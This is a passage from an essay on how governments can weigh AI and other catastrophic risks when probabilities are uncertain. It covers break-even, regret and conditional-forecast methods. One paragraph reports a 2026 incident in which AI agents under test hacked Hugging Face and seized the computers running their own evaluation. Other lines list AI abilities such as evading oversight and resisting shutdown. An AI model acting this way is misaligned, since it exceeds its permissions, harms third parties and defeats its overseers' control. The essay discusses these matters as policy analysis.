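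Narayanan and Kapoor's main addition is a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and research could show this. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative because the asteroid was either on course for the Earth or not. They put catastrophe from misaligned AI in the same category, and nuclear war in the other, because no amount of research will reveal in advance whether a nuclear war will happen. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that governments can separate out speculative risks and give them lower priority. YR4 is an odd example to use in support of giving such risks lower priority, since astronomers kept measuring it because the threat might have been real. In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that would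 reduce the uncertainty.

Evidence about AI is arriving faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected in 2024, when they wrote that little could change anyone's mind. Christiano cites a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that badly behaved systems would fail minor tests long before anyone trusted them with important decisions. These agents did fail during a test, but the damage spread beyond it. Citizens can examine an incident like this, although getting from it to a 50% probability still takes judgement.

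Readers of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can assume it is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. This is also a claim about the probability of extinction, and it is no better supported by a reference class than the claims they reject. Their main reasons are that restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure, but people who want restrictions also give reasons for their view.

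Some policies would help whether AI develops as earlier technologies did or becomes superintelligent. These policies avoid this problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people on both sides will support them. Promoting open models is not one of them. Making powerful AI widely available would spread power and strengthen defences in the first case, but could release something uncontrollable in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thought the second outcome had a 30% chance would probably not give that advice, so it depends on a judgement that the chance is much lower.

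## Making decisions when the probability is uncertain

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of six threats over the next thirty years: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The act, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), defined an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction, a narrower meaning than Ord's, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It called for estimates of likelihood only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

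### An assessment with few probabilities

The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on each threat and described its likelihood and, separately, the quality of the evidence. (This is Anu Narayanan, not Arvind Narayanan, the critic of AI probabilities.)

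| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide hits every 10 million years or so | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.0067% a year, or one supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen, but the record is incomplete and the global effects are uncertain |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Robust temperature predictions for the near term, weaker ones for later decades |
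| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered disease |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

These figures describe how often an object hits Earth, a volcano erupts or a war starts, not how likely extinction is. In earlier cases, most of the disagreement was about whether anyone would survive such an event. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a disaster would lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction, but they add that this does not mean the probability is low.

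They give two reasons for not making probabilities the main result. First, the evidence is too thin for many of the threats, and they doubt that careful questioning of experts would help much with very new ones. Second, the threats arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked the same questions about each threat, covering its causes, its possible consequences and what people could do about it. A chart with no probability axis then places the threats by the quality of the evidence and by how much of the world they would affect.

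Willis and colleagues say that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on human decisions about how to build and use the systems. They think the risk is probably rising but can't say by how much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on a larger group, with more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel that included nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report states that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI "vary widely". It also lists abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown.

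It is accurate to say that expert estimates "vary widely", but a reader can't tell from this whether they range from 1% to 5% or, as in the 2022 tournament, from one in a million to 37%. A finance ministry can't do much with "deeply uncertain" either. Willis and colleagues list possible measures against AI risk, from monitoring AI systems after release to pausing development until safety protocols exist. These measures differ enormously in cost, and choosing between them requires at least a rough idea of how large the risk would have to be to justify each one.

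### The probability at which a measure pays for itself

An analyst can work that out without knowing the risk. *Break-even analysis* means calculating the probability at which the benefit of a measure equals its cost, then checking whether the available estimates are above or below it. If a measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of a risk whose full loss would be worth *V*, it pays when

*p* × *r* × *V* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*r* × *V*)

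An invented country of 300 million people values each life at $10 million, so the death of everyone in it would be a loss of $3,000 trillion. Its government is considering two policies. A $3 billion research programme would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from AI, and a restriction on AI development would remove 10% of the risk but cost the economy $6 trillion. The last two columns use the tournament's medians for superforecasters and experts.

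| Measure | Break-even probability | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Worth it | Worth it |
| Restriction | 2% | Not worth it | Worth it |

The government can fund the research without deciding which group to believe, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Someone would have to put the risk below 1 in 10,000 to oppose the research on these grounds, as the college graduates did when they answered in odds. The government does have to decide which group to believe before it can decide on the restriction, because the 2% threshold lies between the two groups' estimates.

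Economists infer the $10 million figure from what people pay to avoid small risks, not from what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. If people will typically pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This method suits the research well because it costs only $10 per person. The restriction costs $20,000 per person, which many households could not pay however serious they thought the danger was, and the valuation is much less reliable for sums that large.

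### Other uncertain inputs

The 1% and the 10% in the example are assumptions, and in real cases such figures are usually judgements too. The formula multiplies effectiveness by risk, so a tenfold mistake in either has the same effect on the result. If the research programme removed only 0.01% of the risk, it would break even at a risk of 1%, and the two groups would disagree about the research as well. A government that tried to avoid the argument about probabilities would still have to judge whether safety research works.

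A measure can also create risks. Suppose the restriction pushed AI development into secret military projects and so added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of extinction. It would then break even at 4% instead of 2%, and even the experts' estimate would be too low to justify it. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%, the restriction removes only 0.038 points of risk, so any added risk larger than that would make it harmful even if it cost nothing.

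The thresholds also depend on when the danger comes, because governments usually give less weight to later benefits. The tournament's estimates cover the period to 2100. If all the danger came at the end of that period, in about 75 years, and the government discounted by 3% a year, both thresholds would rise about ninefold, to 0.09% for the research and 18% for the restriction. At either estimate, the research would still pass and the restriction would fail. The effect would be smaller if the danger came much sooner, as most people who worry about AI expect.

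### Two calculations for the United States

Shulman and Thornley make a calculation of this kind for real policies in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They consider global catastrophe rather than extinction, counting nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war and get a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

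They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They assume that the whole set would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, a world population just under nine billion, and a value of $7 million per life, the lowest official figure they found, the benefit is

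0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ≈ $1.3 trillion

Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. They calculate that about 80% of the benefit would go to people already alive, and that share alone still exceeds the cost. If they assume a 0.5-point reduction, which they consider a better estimate, and use less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

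Shulman and Thornley state effectiveness in percentage points, so their calculation does not use the 17%, and the size of the risk matters only for judging whether a reduction of 0.1 points is believable. On their cautious assumptions, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 points, which is one-thirtieth of a 1.85% risk and seems achievable. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the same measures would have to remove a third of it, and that would take far more evidence to believe. To support the figure of 0.1 points, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds consistent with the evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the result depends on this judgement.

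The economist Charles Jones worked out how much the United States should spend on the risk from AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of their national income (GDP) in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. A simplified version of his formula is

share of income spent / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

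Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of at least 0.01. The value of an average American's remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP every year to reduce the risk.

His full model gives a higher answer. It assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that unlimited effort could remove half of this risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, with no value placed on future generations. He also ran the model ten million times, with risks from 0 to 2% and a wide range of values for the other main inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs because the risk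 was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

In Jones's approximation, with his other baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.33%. The tournament experts' 3% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.4% a decade, just above that threshold. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, well below it. The average of Jones's range is more than twice the experts' rate and about twenty times the superforecasters'. His range is reasonable for somebody who expects the danger to come early, but a reader who doesn't has no reason to accept the 8.1%.

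Averaging the results is also a problem because each run gives the best amount for a government that knows which run is correct. A real government has to choose without knowing, and its best choice need not be the average across runs. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is". Jones is confident only that it is far above current spending. That claim is easier to defend than 8.1%, although the runs in which the best amount is zero count against it too.

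### Very small probabilities of very large losses

Neither of these calculations needs to count people who aren't yet born. Doing so changes them a great deal. When Jones adds future people equal in number to those now alive, and gives each a life worth twice the present average, his baseline spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. But if humanity survives, the number of future people could be far larger than that. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people might live in the future and that the government in the invented example values each of them at $10 million. The restriction, which needed a 2% risk to break even, would now need only

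$6 trillion / (0.1 × $10²³) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 6 in 10 billion. Almost anyone who worries about AI at all would give a higher probability, and so would many people who don't. A government that reasoned in this way would have to pay for any expensive scheme that somebody could plausibly connect with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction.

Shulman and Thornley say that the argument from future generations "overshoots". Taken seriously, it would support paying scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small risk, and building underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would also support cutting pensions and medical care to pay for these measures. No democratic government could keep such policies for long. Willis and colleagues cite the political scientist Joseph Nye, who objected to a "dictatorship of future generations over the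 present one".

Nobody can estimate probabilities this small well enough to use them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that the chance of a mistake in a safety calculation is often far larger than the calculated risk. The same is true of a calculation that supports a restriction. An opponent could claim that the restriction adds a one-in-a-billion risk, perhaps by leaving the world too poor to deflect an asteroid. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that claim would be as decisive as the original one, and no evidence could show which effect was larger.

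One response is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as 1 in 100,000, but the result then depends on how people divide up the risk. If 10,000 laboratories each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction every year, each would fall below the cut-off, although together they would pose a risk of about 1% a year. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the total risk from an activity, and somebody has to decide what counts as one activity.

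Shulman and Thornley prefer to let present citizens decide how much the future is worth to them. The government would fund everything that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever else citizens were willing to pay for to help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to the far future. It would also stop a tiny probability from overriding everything else, because citizens are willing to pay only a limited amount. People who think the future matters enormously would have to persuade their fellow citizens. That seems right in a democracy, though the citizens' valuation could still be wrong.

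### Options that do acceptably under many assumptions

If people can't agree on a probability, a government can look for options that give tolerable results whichever estimate is right. This is the aim of *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, an author of the RAND assessment, helped develop. Analysts test each option under many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and redesign it to fail less badly there. The RAND assessment describes "stress tests" of this kind as an advantage of studying how a disaster might unfold instead of focusing on its probability.

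One way to compare options is by *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. The table shows the regret, in trillions of dollars, for the invented country if it can choose only one course. It also includes an additional view, that the risk is just 1 in 100,000.

| If the risk is | No action | Research programme | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0 | 0.003 | 6.0 |
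| 0.38% | 0.1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 3.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |

The research programme has the smallest maximum regret, so a government that wanted to limit its regret would choose it. This method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each row is, but its result depends on which rows are included. Adding a row for a 10% risk, the level that Carlsmith's revised estimate exceeds, would raise the research programme's maximum regret to $21 trillion and leave the restriction's at $6 trillion, so the government would choose the restriction instead.

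A government could also accept a range of probabilities, say 0.38% to 3%, and apply a cautious rule to it. If it prepares for the worst figure, it acts as though the risk were 3% and chooses the restriction. If it minimises its largest regret across the range, it chooses the research. If it adopts only measures whose benefits exceed their costs across the whole range, it again funds the research and does not impose the restriction. The first rule guards only against extinction, while the other two also guard against wasting $6 trillion. Preparing for the worst figure also lets the person with the highest accepted estimate decide the policy.

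The better candidates for robust measures are ones that people already have reason to want. Shulman and Thornley point out that their measures against pandemics pay for themselves even if nothing worse than another coronavirus pandemic ever happens. That pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as severe have struck about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth

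0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

which is more than the measures would cost. This argument relies on a rough frequency instead of a guess about extinction, and any reduction in the risk of extinction is an additional benefit.

Preparations for one disaster can also help with another. For a severe solar storm, which could damage electricity grids, Willis and colleagues suggest spare transformers, small local grids and stores of food. The same measures would help if an AI system disrupted the grid, and Willis and colleagues list damage to critical infrastructure among the dangers of AI. Yet in their table of measures they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI, because it is so uncertain how a disaster might happen. That seems a mistake, since general preparations are most useful when nobody knows which disaster is coming.

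Robust measures that everyone can support may still leave most of the extinction risk in place if the more worried people are right. Spare transformers, for example, would do little against an AI system that was trying to take control, the scenario behind most of the high estimates.

### Precaution when both choices carry risk

Under the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. A stronger form requires anyone who wants to do something that might be dangerous to show first that it is safe. Kent's demand for agreed limits before a collider experiment was close to the stronger form. It suited that case because delaying the experiment would have endangered hardly anyone.

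With many other threats, people could die whichever choice a government makes. Stopping research on flu viruses might prevent one from escaping but also delay a vaccine. A rule that forbids any option with a chance of disaster can't be used to choose when every option has one. Willis and colleagues use the term *net risk* for the risk that remains after subtracting the benefits of a technology and the effect of any safeguards. They apply it to AI, pandemics and climate change but hardly to asteroids or supervolcanoes, which have no benefits to subtract.

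In an earlier paper, Jones studied how much existential risk people should accept in return for rapid economic growth from AI. He found that if AI also made people live longer, fairly large risks could be worth taking. A later essay with the same main title, *The AI Dilemma*, allows for a pause to work on safety and for some economic growth without AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks. A pause would only delay the benefits of AI, which would all be lost if AI were given up for good.

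Suppose that advanced AI would bring medical treatments that saved a million lives a year. A one-year delay would then mean a million more deaths, or 0.0125% of a world population of eight billion. On average, a one-year pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Extinction is permanent and a pause isn't, which is a good reason to lean towards pausing. But someone would still have to judge whether a particular pause would reduce the risk even that much or would only let less careful developers catch up, and precaution was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

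### Ranking threats and measures

Some uses of a probability, such as ranking threats, require less accuracy than a cost-benefit test. If a person's estimates are all too high by the same factor, the ranking is still correct. The college graduates' answers fit this pattern, because the answer format changed their estimates far more than it changed the ratio of their estimates for AI to their estimates for all causes together.

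A ranking needs a measure that separates the threats, though. In the survey of 272 experts, three-quarters of the risks passed the same 10% mark, so that mark is little help in deciding what to work on first. According to a summary of that survey, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the experts also thought that users and other affected people were the most vulnerable, and that developers and governing bodies had the most responsibility for reducing the risks. A government could act on that finding without using the probabilities.

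Spending money on a less likely threat can prevent more risk if the money removes a larger share of that threat. Suppose that one threat has a 3% chance of causing extinction and that $1 billion would remove a ten-thousandth of that risk. Another has a 0.1% chance, but $1 billion would remove a hundredth. Spending the money on the second threat would prevent more than three times as much risk, although that threat is thirty times less likely to cause extinction. This is why it made sense to pay for surveys of the sky even though few people rank asteroids among the most likely threats.

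### Forecasts that depend on a warning sign

Karger and colleagues warned in March 2022, before their tournament began, that ordinary forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing existential risk forecasts that people can act on. A government can't learn from a single probability for 2100 what to watch for in the meantime. In the adversarial collaboration, the list of nearer events on which the two sides disagreed was more useful than the gap between their estimates.

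In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method of finding such events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, looking for earlier developments that would most change their estimates. A *conditional tree* is a diagram that links these developments, with a probability for each one and a revised estimate of the final risk if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, reported that the questions from these interviews were more informative than a comparison set produced by existing methods. If there were no real difference, a result that strong would occur by chance about one time in forty.

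Anyone can now forecast some of the results. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) covers whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, a slightly broader outcome than extinction. For each of the four most informative nearer-term questions, it includes two forecasts of that outcome, one if the answer is yes and one if it is no.

The invented country could use forecasts like these. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that testers will soon find an AI system able to evade its developers' control. If they do, the risk of extinction is 6%, and if they don't, it is 0.5%. The overall risk is then

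0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.6%

This is below the restriction's break-even point of 2%, so imposing the restriction now would lose $1.2 trillion on average. But a government that imposed it only after a "yes" would gain $12 trillion if the answer was "yes" and lose nothing if it was "no", for an average gain of $2.4 trillion. Preparing the restriction and waiting for the test is therefore better than either imposing it now or ruling it out. The advantage disappears if the warning comes too late for the restriction to work, which Soares expected to happen with AI.

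Forecasters can check their estimate for the warning sign within a few years and build up a record on similar questions. They can't check the 6% and the 0.5% that way, so a conditional forecast makes only part of the estimate testable. A conditional forecast can also mislead a government about cause and effect. Forecasters might give a higher risk if strict AI laws pass than if they don't because frightening events tend to lead to strict laws, not because the laws are dangerous.

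For a July 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI and safeguards would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In that case, compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would lower it to 0.4%.

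A government can use these answers without taking a view on extinction. The safeguards would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people by 1.1 percentage points, preventing at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, that is worth at least $11 billion a year worldwide. The 1.1 points are the specialists' judgement, but even if they overstated the effect tenfold, screening would still be worthwhile at a cost of $1 billion a year.

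Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but a separate evaluation found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Anyone who stood by their conditional forecast therefore had to raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% at once. They could object that solving problems on paper is much easier than making a virus in a laboratory. That may well be true, but it would mean the test was a poor choice of warning sign.
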